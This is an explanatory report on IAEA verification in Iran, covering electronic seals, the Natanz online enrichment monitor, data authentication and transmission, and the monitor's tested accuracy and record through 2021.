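Germany's support programme for the IAEA developed the EOSS with Euratom's participation, according to Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004). The IAEA requires such devices to be tested for resistance to heat, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic interference before it accepts them for inspections.

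The seal contains a small laser and a light sensor, one at each end of the external fibre loop. The laser sends a pulse about eight times a second. Light takes only about five millionths of a second to go round even a kilometre-long loop, which the EOSS can support. If the sensor does not detect the pulse almost at once, the seal records that the loop is open. It also checks for light while the laser is off. Any such light must have come from another source, so the seal records it as a sign of tampering.

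The designers chose fibre because it is generally harder than electrical wire to tap, bypass or repair. The light travels in a core 9 micrometres wide, about an eighth the width of a human hair, so anyone splicing in a substitute would have to align it very precisely. As of 2011, the IAEA knew of no way to do this in the gap between two pulses.

The housing needs protection too, because an intruder could try to alter the log without touching the fibre. Small switches inside the tamper-indicating enclosure detect when it opens, and a foil of very fine wires lines the walls to detect drilling. Either signal, or a very low temperature, makes the seal delete its keys, the secret numbers it uses to encrypt its data and prove where they came from. Without the keys, the seal cannot produce a record that the IAEA would accept as genuine, and the inspector will notice that it no longer works.

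The seal needs electricity to delete its keys, so a separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, keeps enough power in reserve to do this. Two lithium AA cells provide the main supply and last two years, long enough for about 500 million checks of the loop at eight pulses a second. The AA cells and the connectors sit in an outer compartment, where IAEA staff can replace them without opening the part that holds the keys.

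### Reading the log

To read the seal, an inspector connects a computer or a dedicated reader by cable. The seal uses its keys to check that the request comes from an authorised user, then sends its encrypted records. One cable can serve up to 32 seals, so an inspector can read a row of containers from a single connection. A computer elsewhere on the site can use the same wiring to collect the seals' status automatically, which the 2015 deal permitted.

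Richter describes three sets of records:

- The seal log lists every opening and closing of the fibre loop.
- The user log lists each time someone logged on or off or generated new keys, and any request that the seal refused.
- The state-of-health log covers battery use and the highest and lowest temperatures.

Suppose inspectors close a seal on a storeroom in March and return in June. The log shows one opening, on 20 April at 14:10, and a closing at 15:05. The inspectors know that the room was open for 55 minutes, but not who went in or what they did there. If the operator had declared that it would replace a failed centrifuge that afternoon, the inspectors can compare the times and count the machines. Otherwise, they can ask the operator why the room was opened at that time.

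The IAEA can connect an EOSS to a surveillance system so that opening the seal triggers a picture, and inspectors don't have to search through months of images to find the opening. The operator's staff may also attach an EOSS themselves, provided that IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. This saves the IAEA a trip each time a container needs sealing, but inspectors then need other evidence, usually from a camera, of what went into the container.

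### Wireless seals and newer designs

Running cables to every container is expensive, but without a cable, inspectors learn that a seal has been opened only at their next visit. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on safeguards, addressed both problems with the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array. *The development and application of the remotely monitored sealing array* (2010) describes a relatively cheap seal that sends coded pulses from a low-power light-emitting diode around its fibre loop and transmits by radio to a nearby collecting unit. By 2019 the seal was in use and its data could be sent on to IAEA headquarters over the internet, according to *Future directions for C/S technologies and approaches* (Smartt, 2019), a Sandia presentation on containment and surveillance.

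Smartt's presentation also listed the EOSS as being phased out. Three years earlier, Sandia and Jülich had examined what it would take to keep the seal reliable and usable for another decade, in Smartt, Brotz and colleagues' *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*. Replacement has been slow. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that a new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had begun to replace the EOSS and was in place at eight facilities in four countries. The IAEA finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

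The word "asymmetric" in the new seal's name probably refers to its cryptography. The EOSS authenticates its data with Triple DES, in which the seal and the reader share a secret key, so anyone who can check a record could also forge one. In an asymmetric system, the seal signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public one. The IAEA could then let the host country verify a seal's records without giving it the means to fake them.

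The IAEA also eventually wants to replace all the copper and brass caps with a new seal, which it demonstrated at its general conference in 2022 and planned to use more widely from 2023. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. It has no battery and doesn't record times, but an inspector can check it on site with a handheld reader. Replacing all the caps will take many seals, since inspectors verified 27,900 seals worldwide in 2021.

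### What the IAEA sealed in Iran

The clearest case is the OLEM, whose components, including the computer that processed the readings, were all under IAEA seal, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. The seals protected the measurement as well as the hardware, because someone who could reach the detector or the computer might change the enrichment level the OLEM reported. World Nuclear News does not name the type of seal. The seals may not have been electronic, since the IAEA often uses metal caps on its own equipment.

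For the surplus centrifuges, IAEA reports use the broader phrase "continuous monitoring", which could mean seals, cameras or both. Besides old IR-1 machines, the stock in Hall B included two cascades of 164 more advanced centrifuges, which Iran had moved there from the pilot plant by January 2016 (IAEA, 2016). On 15 January 2017, the IAEA verified that Iran had also finished transferring surplus equipment from the Fordow plant (Amano, 2017). A quarterly IAEA report (2016) found that Iran had not withdrawn any IR-1s from storage. Intact seals on the store could have supported this finding, but so could camera recordings or a count of the machines.

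It is less clear whether the IAEA put seals on the 1,044 centrifuges that stayed at Fordow. In August 2016 Iran took two of them out of their cascades, modified them and installed them separately for stable isotope research, according to an IAEA report on Iran Watch's website. Any seals in that wing had to allow for such permitted work.

Seals are probably also used on UF6 containers. Richter lists them as an option at enrichment plants for containers in storage and during handling. But this is general practice and does not show which cylinders in Iran had seals, or what type.

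The EOSS is the most likely model for the electronic seals in Iran, though the IAEA has not confirmed this. It was the agency's main electronic seal when the deal took effect, and its cable network fits the deal's wording about seals that communicate "within nuclear sites". No public IAEA document appears to link the seals to particular rooms or objects.

### What inspectors concluded from intact seals in April 2022

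The IAEA also sealed machines that made centrifuge parts. On 4 April 2022 Iran told the agency that it had moved a set of these machines from a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, to Natanz. They made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of tube. Inspectors went to see the machines the same day. The IAEA reported that all of them were still under its seals "and, therefore, were not operating".

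That conclusion requires the seals to have been genuine and intact, which the inspectors could check. It also requires the IAEA to have attached them so that nobody could run a machine without breaking one, though its report does not describe the attachment or the type of seal. The conclusion covers only those machines since the IAEA sealed them, and does not show whether Iran was making the same parts with other machines elsewhere.

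The IAEA could reach this conclusion without any recordings. At Esfahan, by contrast, it relied on cameras to monitor the production of centrifuge parts, and Iran was withholding the footage. The International Crisis Group noted in its account of the same weeks that the IAEA could not confirm whether production there had begun.

The seals at Natanz showed that the machines were idle, so they had to come off when the machines started. Iran asked for cameras on 9 April, and on 12 April the IAEA installed them and then removed the seals. The next day, Iran announced that the machines would start work. Installing the cameras first avoided a gap in the IAEA's continuity of knowledge during the changeover, but afterwards the IAEA depended on recordings that it expected to receive only if Iran returned to the deal.

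### Vulnerabilities and the IAEA's response

Before the IAEA authorises a seal, an independent body looks for ways to defeat it so that the designers can correct the weaknesses. According to Richter, this assessment covers hardware and firmware (the built-in software), including encryption and authentication methods. Sandia assessed the EOSS in this way in the late 1990s. Public statements about vulnerability tend to be general because detailed results would help an intruder.

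Even the general statements are not very reassuring. According to the 2010 account of Sandia's wireless seal, many seals then in use, and the ways inspectors applied them, gave less confidence and slower detection than newer technology could offer. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, published in 2025, argues that intruders' abilities keep growing and that seals urgently need better tamper indication and identification. Both come from a laboratory that develops new seals and has some interest in finding fault with the old ones. But the IAEA has been replacing its metal cap and the EOSS, which suggests that it too saw room for improvement.

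Electronic seals also have problems that metal caps do not. If the battery fails, the record stops, and inspectors lose continuity of knowledge even if nobody opened anything. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested seals for a Russian store of weapons material at Mayak and found that static discharges easily disabled one type of electronic seal. The laboratory recommended the metal cap for the containers themselves, partly because the electronic reader and software might become obsolete during the store's 50-year life. The IAEA had this problem with VACOSS when the manufacturer stopped supporting it.

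The IAEA guards against a defeated seal mainly by not relying on one device. Where the material would be difficult to measure again, the agency often covers each plausible route for removing it with two devices that work on different principles, such as two types of seal, or a seal and a camera. A trick or fault that affects one device should then leave the other working.

Inspectors also check the container, which Richter thought had received too little attention. They can scan its surface with a laser and compare the scan with an earlier one to reveal cuts and new welds. The IAEA used this method on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024. Someone must visit the site to make these checks and to read any seal that lacks a remote connection. Those visits ended in Iran in February 2026, when the IAEA stopped all field verification there (IAEA, 2026).

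## How did the readings get from the plant to the inspectors and to Vienna?

The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) sent its signals through sealed tubing to a sealed computer in the main Natanz plant. The computer calculated the enrichment level, stored it and transmitted it in encrypted form. The 2015 nuclear deal provided for automatic transmission only within the site, so an inspector almost certainly had to carry or report a reading to headquarters in Vienna.

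### From the pipe to the cabinet

A reading starts as electrical pulses from the gamma-ray detector and signals from the pressure and temperature sensors. Someone who could reach the cable carrying these signals might add pulses, remove some, or substitute a recording from a day when the plant was complying. The computer would then calculate correctly from false data, and no later protection could reveal the error.

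The defences on this stretch are therefore mainly physical. The IAEA sealed the boxes that held the OLEM's components, joined them with special tubing, and used a paint that shows attempts at tampering. It controlled the equipment and the seals, while Iran controlled the building, the pipe, the mains electricity and perhaps the pressure gauge.

The Oak Ridge design for the OLEM, by Younkin and colleagues, includes a network for obtaining authenticated pressure measurements. The design connects detectors and junction boxes throughout a plant to several collection nodes, with spare capacity in case one part fails. It also includes a gateway for EOSS seals, so the seals could send data over the same network as the enrichment monitors. The team designed it for large commercial plants, and the single OLEM at Natanz may have needed only part of it.

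Sealed tubing and cabinets also have weaknesses. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan of technical work for which the agency wanted outside support, described the existing method of detecting tampering with instrument cabinets as obsolete and said a new one was urgently needed. The plan also included a test of time-domain reflectometry, in which a device sends a short electrical pulse along a cable and records any echoes. A cut or splice reflects part of the pulse, and the delay shows where it is. In a typical cable, a pulse travels about 20 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the echo from a splice 30 metres away returns after about 300 billionths of a second.

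This system was still in performance tests in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's report to its member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still listed faster detection of breaches, including damage to the tubing, as a need. These documents concern IAEA instruments worldwide and are not evidence that anyone tampered with the OLEM.

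### Encryption and authentication

Once the computer has calculated a result, encryption and authentication can protect it, in addition to the metal enclosure. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key. Authentication proves that the message came from a particular device and that nobody altered it on the way. Encrypting a message does not automatically authenticate it.

Suppose the OLEM measures an enrichment level of 4.05%, above the deal's 3.67% cap, which the computer writes as 405. The computer and the inspector share the secret number 812, used only for this message. The computer adds 812 to 405 to get 1217 and sends only the last three digits, 217. The inspector adds back the missing 1000, subtracts 812 and gets 405. An eavesdropper who sees only 217 learns nothing about the enrichment level.

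But an intruder who can change the message could subtract 44 and pass on 173. The inspector would subtract 812 from 1173 and get 361, or 3.61%, within the cap. This would hide a breach without the intruder learning the secret number. Real encryption is much more complicated, but some common methods allow the same kind of change unless a separate check protects the message.

A digital signature provides that check. This example uses a method called RSA with very small numbers. The computer has a private number, 587, that never leaves its sealed cabinet. Anyone may know the two public numbers, 3 and 943.

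1. To sign the reading, the computer raises 405 to the power of 587 and divides by 943. The remainder, 431, is the signature, and the computer sends it along with the reading.
2. To check it, the inspector raises 431 to the power of 3, which gives 80,062,991, and divides by 943. The remainder is 405, which matches the reading.
3. If an intruder changes the reading to 361 and leaves the signature alone, the inspector's calculation still gives 405. The mismatch exposes the change.

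The correct signature for 361 is 285, but the intruder needs the private number to calculate it. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private number by factoring 943 into 23 × 41. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes finding the factors much harder.

A signed record also needs the time, the identity of the device and a serial number. Otherwise, an intruder could copy a genuine reading of 3.61% on Monday, signature included, and send it on Tuesday in place of that day's reading. Serial numbers also expose deletions, because a jump from record 1041 to record 1043 shows that record 1042 is missing.

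The IAEA mentions encryption in its description of the OLEM but does not give an authentication method. The OLEM very probably had one, since the Oak Ridge design already provided for authenticated data.

Encryption keeps details of Iran's plant from outsiders, while authentication protects the IAEA against altered readings, including any altered by Iran. Encryption can make a host country suspicious, because its officials cannot read what the equipment is sending. One solution is to sign the data but leave them readable inside the plant, and encrypt them only when they leave the site.

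### State-of-health messages and missing data

If an instrument sends no data, inspectors cannot tell whether there was nothing to record or the instrument has stopped working. Unattended instruments therefore also send state-of-health data, which describe the condition of the equipment, such as its power supply and any faults. Where the IAEA has a direct connection, its technicians can diagnose a fault from Vienna and plan repairs before a part fails. In 2022 the IAEA was extending the program that displays the status of its connected instruments so that the program would also open repair requests automatically, which means a loss of data is likely to appear first as a maintenance problem.

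The OLEM had duplicate components and could run on batteries, so a power cut at Natanz would not have stopped it immediately. The IAEA has not published how long the batteries lasted.

A missing message is not proof of a violation. The cause could be a power cut, a damaged cable, a failed computer or deliberate interference. To find out which, inspectors can compare what they received with the record stored in the cabinet, and then examine the seals. The IAEA has not published its procedure for the OLEM, but the design of the equipment allows these conclusions:

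| What inspectors find | Likely explanation | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A message is missing, but the stored record is complete and the seals are intact | The transmission failed while the measurement continued | They can recover the readings, so continuity of knowledge survives |
| The stored record has a gap too, but the seals are intact | The monitor stopped, for example because its battery ran out | The enrichment level during the gap is unknown, and they need samples or other evidence |
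| A seal is broken, the tubing is damaged or a signature fails the check | Someone may have tampered with the system | They cannot rely on readings since the last successful check, and they need an explanation from the host |

Repeated faults deserve suspicion even if each has an innocent explanation, because a host that controls the mains supply could cause frequent short failures until inspectors saw gaps as normal.

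### The room at Natanz and the journey to Vienna

The data went from the cabinet to the IAEA's working space on the site, where the deal also let inspectors keep equipment. Any cable between the two ran through buildings Iran controlled, which was a good reason to encrypt and authenticate the data before they left the cabinet.

Inspectors could check the enrichment level themselves, in the room or at the monitor. The IAEA has separate software for collecting the OLEM's data and for reviewing them. Its plan for 2022–2023 still included producing final, stable versions of both.

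After that, moving the readings depended on inspectors, and Iran had a say in who they were. The deal required Iran to issue long-term visas and to raise the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months. But Iran only had to accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans.

The IAEA distinguishes between facilities that send their data to headquarters over a network and facilities where inspectors collect the data and carry them there by hand. Natanz almost certainly belonged to the second group. An inspector would have copied the recordings onto a storage device and taken it to Vienna, where analysts could check the signatures again. Carrying data by hand takes longer but need not make them less trustworthy, because the signatures remain valid however long the journey takes.

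An inspector who saw a reading of 4% could have reported it to Vienna the same day, without waiting for a flight. Analysts at headquarters would not yet have had the gamma-ray spectra behind the reading, and they would have wanted them before accusing Iran of a breach, since a growing wall deposit could also raise the reading. Once satisfied, the IAEA could act before its next regular report was due. The UN Security Council had asked the IAEA's director general to report "at any time" if there were reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance.

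### What the 25% figure counted

The IAEA Bulletin of June 2016 reported that remote surveillance systems were "transmitting 25% more images and nuclear data to the IAEA each day" than before the deal took effect, and almost twice as many as before 2014. This seems to contradict the account above, because a reader could easily take it to mean a live connection between Iran and Vienna.

A chart in the same article helps to explain the number. It shows that, compared with the period before 2014, surveillance grew by more than 52% under the interim agreement that preceded the deal and by more than 90% under the deal itself. If the IAEA had received 100 images a day before 2014, it would have received about 152 under the interim agreement and 25% more than that, about 190, under the deal.

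The chart shows "images a day", so the 25% figure refers mostly or entirely to cameras. The chart appears to cover all of Iran, where the IAEA was monitoring 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations, and it has no separate figure for the OLEM.

The article does not give the images' destination either. "To the IAEA" could mean the agency's rooms at Iranian sites, and a camera that sends pictures to another room on the same site is already a remote system, so the sentence could describe on-site transmission.

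The Belfer Center's *Inspections and Monitoring* says the deal ruled out direct transmission, but it was written before the deal took effect and could only interpret the text. Iran could have agreed to more than the text required, though no public IAEA document appears to record such an agreement. Most likely, neither the OLEM's readings nor the camera images went straight from Iran to headquarters.

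### Direct connections in other countries

Direct transmission is routine elsewhere. The IAEA began using it in 1998 and says its network connected 148 nuclear facilities in 33 countries in January 2022. The network carried more than 1,790 separate data streams that year. The number of facilities was growing by about 5% a year, which would bring it to roughly 180 by early 2026, but the agency's August 2025 report does not give a newer total.

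Remote data transmission is the IAEA's term for sending data from instruments at a facility to its headquarters or a regional office, usually through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted channel across the public internet. The volume of data doubled in three years to about a terabyte a month in 2021, largely because newer cameras produce bigger files. The agency was developing a small device that combines the VPN with digital signatures, so that modern instruments would no longer need a separate computer on site to collect their data. It wanted the whole network tested for weaknesses at least every two years.

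Many operators like remote monitoring mainly because it means fewer inspector visits. The IAEA estimated that it saved the agency about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. It can also spare operators from waiting for an inspector. At Chernobyl in Ukraine, workers load spent nuclear fuel into containers and weld them shut, which makes the contents much harder to check. The IAEA built a system there that combines instrument data with the operator's declarations and can signal the operator to proceed or hold within 2 to 48 hours, without an inspector on site.

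Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA also approved procedures for routine remote transmission from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Its draft plans for a large fuel plant under construction in Japan rely on the same method.

Such connections are especially useful when inspectors cannot travel freely, as during the war in Ukraine. The IAEA says remote data collection, together with cameras and other unattended instruments, has played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where the fighting limited access. If inspectors had needed to collect every recording in person, they could not have monitored those facilities until they could reach them again.

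But a connection to Vienna does not guarantee an immediate warning. The IAEA thought running the network was easier than producing software to handle so much data in so many formats. In January 2026, its list of needed capabilities still included real-time detection of highly enriched uranium at plants that declare only low-enriched uranium (IAEA).

### Why a host might refuse

The OLEM at Natanz produced little enough data to send over a slow connection. If it recorded a spectrum every ten minutes, with 1,024 energy channels and four bytes per channel, one detector would have produced about 0.6 megabytes a day, which a 1990s telephone modem could have sent in a minute and a half.

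A host is more likely to worry about what others could learn from the data. Continuous readings of pressure and enrichment show when a plant starts, stops or has technical trouble. This information could help a commercial competitor, or a government looking for the best moment to sabotage the plant. The Security Council asked the IAEA in its resolution to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets.

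Any outside connection could also give an attacker a way in. Iran had particular reason to fear this, because the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, had damaged centrifuges at Natanz. A device that only lets data out would reduce the danger, but the host would have to trust it.

A host country also has a political reason to keep recordings on its territory, because it can bargain over them, as Iran did after February 2021. It loses that advantage once copies reach Vienna. Iran also had less to gain from remote transmission than an ordinary operator, because the deal already allowed inspectors to visit Natanz every day.

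### What on-site transmission cost in speed

If the enrichment level at Natanz had risen above 3.67% on a Friday evening, how soon the IAEA could have learned of it would have depended on the route the readings took. This example assumes that the OLEM produced a new result every two hours, as in the American simulation of its design.

| Route | Earliest time the IAEA could see the result |
|---|---|
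| Direct transmission to Vienna | About two hours, if someone or some program was checking |
| On-site transmission, with daily visits | Within about a day |
| On-site transmission, with weekly visits | Within about a week |
| On-site transmission, with no access for inspectors | Not until access resumed |
| Laboratory analysis of a gas sample | Three weeks or more after an inspector took the sample |

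While inspectors visited every day, keeping the data on site delayed their access to it by at most about a day, which is short compared with the wait for a laboratory result. The OLEM could therefore provide most of its benefit without a connection to Vienna.

The loss becomes serious when a host keeps inspectors out, because with on-site transmission Vienna has only the readings that an inspector brought back or reported from the last visit. A host can also cut a direct connection, but headquarters would notice the missing messages within hours and would already have every reading sent before then.

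## How accurate and reliable did the equipment prove to be?

Laboratory tests suggest the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) could measure enrichment to within several percent of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell gas at 4.5% from gas at 3.67%, the cap in the 2015 nuclear deal. The monitor's performance at Natanz is harder to judge, because the IAEA reported its conclusions about Iran's enrichment but apparently not how often the monitor erred or broke down.

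### The IAEA's accuracy targets

The IAEA wanted the OLEM to measure enriched product with an uncertainty of 1%, feed gas with 2% and tails with 3%, according to Smith and colleagues. These are relative uncertainties, so an uncertainty of 1% at an enrichment level of 3.67% is about 0.04 percentage points. Each figure includes both statistical and systematic errors. The software can reduce statistical errors, such as random scatter in gamma-ray counts, by averaging more data, but averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a wrong calibration constant, which shift every reading in the same direction.

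The targets are stricter than checking the cap required because the IAEA also planned to use OLEMs at large commercial plants, to calculate how much uranium-235 went into each cylinder. In that calculation, a 1% error in the enrichment level causes a 1% error in the amount of uranium-235. Inspectors checking a cap can accept a larger error, as long as the monitor catches real breaches without raising many false alarms.

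The number of false alarms depends on how far above the cap the IAEA sets its threshold. The table is based on gas enriched to exactly 3.67% flowing for a year, with the OLEM reporting every two hours, for a total of 4,380 readings. The errors are assumed to be purely random and normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty.

| Distance of the threshold above the cap | Threshold if the uncertainty is 1% | Threshold if the uncertainty is 5% | Expected false alarms |
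|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3.74% | 4.04% | About 100 a year |
| 3 standard deviations | 3.78% | 4.22% | About 6 a year |
| 4 standard deviations | 3.82% | 4.40% | About one in 7 years |

A monitor five times less precise than the target would therefore still detect gas at 4.5% within a few readings, even with the highest threshold, but it could easily miss gas at 3.9%. A careful operator would run slightly below the cap, which would further reduce false alarms.

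### Tests with real gas at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge tested the OLEM by pumping UF6 around a closed loop of pipe. The staff knew the gas's enrichment and could set its pressure, so they could compare the detector's counts with the expected counts.

One series of tests used an aluminium pipe about 10 cm wide with almost no deposit on its wall. At each pressure, the detector counted for at least two hours, long enough to make random scatter negligible. Smith and colleagues compared the results with their computer simulation of the same detector:

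| Enrichment level | Pressure (Torr) | Simulated counts per second | Measured counts per second | Simulation too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 14.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 0.2% | 35.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 0.71% | 10.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 7% |
| 0.71% | 42.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 5% |
| 6.0% | 12.5 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 6% |
| 6.0% | 41.0 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 5% |

These differences are errors in the simulation and would affect the monitor only if the IAEA took its calibration constant from a simulation. A simulated count 5% too low would then make the constant 5% too high, and gas enriched to 3.5% would read as about 3.7%, just above the cap. The IAEA can avoid this by calibrating with gas of known enrichment.

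The large percentage discrepancies at 0.2% enrichment amount to only 0.5 to 1 count per second. Smith and colleagues attributed them to an imperfect background correction and small differences between the real and simulated set-ups. Gas at 0.2% is typical of tails, so these discrepancies matter little for a cap on enriched product.

March-Leuba and colleagues describe another series of tests, run from 4 to 15 August 2014 on the narrower steel pipe. The team used gas at five enrichment levels, from natural uranium at 0.71% to weapons-grade uranium at 93.7%. They calculated the calibration constants from the 4.62% gas, which had given the most consistent data over seven pressures, and used the other four gases to check the calibration.

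The calibration constants had uncertainties of between 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on how the software extracted the uranium-235 signal from the spectrum. An error in the constant carries over directly to the enrichment reading, so calibration alone could have caused an error larger than the 1% that the IAEA allowed for product.

March-Leuba and colleagues concluded that the constant was consistent across the whole range of enrichment levels. Applying the constants to their tabulated counts at the highest pressure tested for each gas gives readings of 5.5% to 6.0% for the 6.0% gas and 2.9% to 3.1% for the 2.97% gas. The worst reading is about 8% too low. Uncertainty in the pressure measurement cannot explain the whole error, because it was about 1 Torr, less than 2% of the 57 Torr in that run.

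The team also had what it called unexpected mishaps and discarded the unreliable data. Discarding the data is reasonable when the aim is to find a calibration constant, but it means that the tests do not show how often the equipment would fail in service. Some of the UF6 also kept reacting with moisture, although the team had heated the steel pipe to 80 °C and treated the loop with fluorine. The team never found the source of the moisture. The loss of UF6 was too small to affect the measurements, but it shows how hard it is to stop the reaction that forms wall deposits.

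### Simulating thousands of cylinders

The loop tests could not show how well the OLEM would work with old deposits and constantly changing pressure. To find out, Smith and colleagues simulated the filling of product, feed and tails cylinders. They ran eight cases, combining four enrichment levels (5%, 2%, 0.7% and 0.2%) with either a light deposit of 100 micrograms per square centimetre or a heavy one of 1,000. For each case they simulated 3,000 cylinders under identical conditions, with five enrichment reports per cylinder. The spread of the 3,000 results showed how much a single report would vary by chance.

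A formula that adds up the effects of random errors in the gamma-ray count, the deposit correction, the pressure and the temperature gave almost the same spread as the other method. The formula is therefore a quick way to predict the OLEM's statistical error at a new plant.

In clean pipes at high pressure, the statistical error was well below the IAEA's targets. With heavy deposits and low pressure, the targets were hard to meet, especially for feed and tails, because an error in estimating the deposit distorts the enrichment reading more at low pressure. In the worked example of the 10 cm pipe, gas enriched to 3% contributes 30 counts per second when the cylinder is nearly full, at 50 Torr. If the software's estimate of the deposit is wrong by 0.1 counts per second, the enrichment reading is wrong by about 0.3%. At the start of filling, at 10 Torr, the gas contributes only 6.7 counts per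 second, and the same mistake causes an error of 1.5%.

The error for a whole cylinder should be smaller, because the IAEA could average the five reports. But the simulations included only statistical errors, not instrument drift, calibration errors or absorption of gamma rays by the gas itself, which can reach nearly 2% for rays from the far side of the pipe. The omitted effects could still have pushed the total error above the targets.

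Smith and colleagues warn against treating their results as equivalent to those from real OLEMs running the IAEA's own software in working plants. The simulations are best read as showing which conditions make the measurement difficult.

### Conditions that misled the software

The same team then simulated conditions that violate the assumptions behind the deposit correction. In every case the gas stayed at 5% enrichment, so any change in the reported level was an error.

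In one case, the background suddenly rose tenfold, as it might if someone placed a uranium cylinder beside the detector. The software was still subtracting the old, smaller background, so it reported an enrichment level that was too high. As new data entered the calculation, it overcorrected and gave readings that were too low. The readings were wrong for about eight to ten hours, roughly the time it takes to fill a cylinder.

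The error could be large enough to look like a serious breach. If the deposit signal in the worked example jumped from 1 to 10 counts per second at the start of filling, the first two-hour report would show 3% gas as nearly 6%. An inspector would need to know whether anything had moved near the detector. A camera or the plant's records could help. The rest of the gamma-ray spectrum could also help, because a nearby cylinder adds counts at energies that the gas hardly produces.

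When the background instead grew tenfold over five days, the errors returned with each new cylinder, every ten hours. The growing background and the rising pressure both increased the count during filling, and the software attributed too much of the increase to the gas. It therefore subtracted too little for the deposit, and the enrichment readings jumped. The simulated growth was about 700 times the average rate in the first months of the 1980s study of header pipes. Ordinary deposit growth should therefore cause far smaller errors, though a leak of damp air could cause larger ones.

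Weak pressure changes caused a more lasting problem. In this simulation, the pressure varied only between 10.3 and 12.8 Torr, and the software's estimate of the background rose and fell with the pressure even though the true background was constant. The software finds the background by extending its fitted line back to zero pressure. It has to extend the line by only a quarter of its length when the data run from 10 to 50 Torr, but by about four times its length over the narrower range here, so a tiny error in the slope becomes a large error in the background.

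This case may be the most relevant to Natanz, where the pressure pattern is not public. If inspectors had to supply the background from samples, the monitor's accuracy depended on how often they updated that background.

### Trials in working plants

*Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO* (2014) gives an operator's reasons for testing equipment in real plants. Conditions there can be very different from those in a laboratory, and company rules, such as those on IT security, can limit what inspectors install. Urenco hosted such trials voluntarily, as long as they were compatible with its operations.

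James Ely and his colleagues reported on a field trial of the prototypes at the IAEA's safeguards symposium in October 2014. The published abstract describes the measurements as precise but does not give the measurement error, the running time or the name of the plant. The prototypes had therefore been tested in a working plant before the IAEA installed the OLEM at Natanz, but the trial does not establish whether they met the targets.

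The best published accuracy figure from a working plant comes from a related device. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a joint presentation by Los Alamos and Urenco, reports that the monitor at Capenhurst was normally accurate to better than 1% and detected changes in enrichment quickly. It also lists jumps in some measurements as a weakness. The device used the same gamma rays as the OLEM, so the result makes the 1% target look achievable. But the figure covers only normal performance, and the exceptions would matter most to an inspector deciding whether an alarm is real.

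After the installation at Natanz, the IAEA planned to introduce the OLEM gradually at enrichment plants in other countries. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger et al., 2016) reported that the agency had installed several measuring units and that tests of the prototypes were continuing. The paper described the OLEM as more precise than earlier monitors, but its abstract gives no figure for the improvement.

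A decade later, Ely called the OLEM valuable to the IAEA in a PNNL article about its possible successor, but he also criticized its deposit correction. He has a stake in the new device, which he is developing, but he also led the team that brought the OLEM into service. His criticism agrees with the simulations, in which the deposit correction was the largest source of error in dirty pipes.

### Service at Natanz and the breach of July 2019

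The OLEM's longest public test began when enrichment resumed at the main Natanz plant on 23 January 2016. For almost three and a half years, the IAEA's quarterly reports stated that Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67% and that it still permitted the use of online enrichment monitors and electronic seals.

If the OLEM reported every two hours throughout that period, it produced about 15,000 readings. The IAEA's conclusion suggests that none of them led to a confirmed breach. Some readings may still have been above the cap if analysts traced them to a deposit or a fault. The agency could also use laboratory samples and inspectors' visits, so its conclusion does not show how well the monitor would have worked alone.

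Iran began to abandon its commitments under the deal on 8 May 2019 (IAEA). That day it announced it would stop observing the 3.67% enrichment cap after 60 days unless the other parties eased the effect of US sanctions. On 7 July it said it was about to exceed the cap, and on 8 July the IAEA told its board that inspectors had verified enrichment above it. Iran gave the new level as about 4.5%.

The IAEA must have based its 8 July confirmation on a measurement at Natanz, because a laboratory result would have taken about three weeks. The measurement most likely came from the OLEM, which the IAEA had installed to measure enrichment there. Inspectors can also measure enrichment with portable instruments and may have used one as a check.

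The laboratory route can take much longer than three weeks if it includes the IAEA's full evaluation. The IAEA (2020) reported that in 2019 the worldwide median time from taking a sample to completing the evaluation report was 113 days for uranium samples and 139 days for samples wiped from surfaces. These figures are for routine work, and the agency can process urgent samples faster, but they show how much time a working monitor can save.

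The IAEA can also analyse samples faster with a transportable system that measures uranium content and enrichment at the plant. It measured 59 samples this way in 2019, and by then had used the system in five countries. Inspectors have to bring the equipment and draw each sample, so they can use it to confirm a suspicion quickly but not to monitor a pipe between visits.

The events of July 2019 are good evidence that the IAEA could confirm a breach within about a day, but weak evidence that it could have discovered a secret one, because Iran had announced two months in advance what it intended to do and when. The breach was also easy to measure. Gas at 4.5% is about 23% above the cap, a much larger difference than the errors of up to 8% in the Oak Ridge data. Its enrichment was also close to that of the gas Oak Ridge had used for calibration, which was 4.62%. A small, unannounced increase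 to 3.8% would have been a harder test, but no such case is known.

From then until February 2021, the OLEM no longer served to verify a limit, but it could still show how far above 3.67% Iran was enriching. This was useful to the IAEA because the plant continued to enrich uranium to up to about 4.5%, and a further increase would have been politically important.

### The power failure of April 2021

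On 11 April 2021, a power failure at Natanz damaged centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel. The outage would have been a useful test of the OLEM's batteries and duplicate parts, but Iran had been withholding the monitor's recordings since February, so the IAEA could not check how well the monitor had worked.
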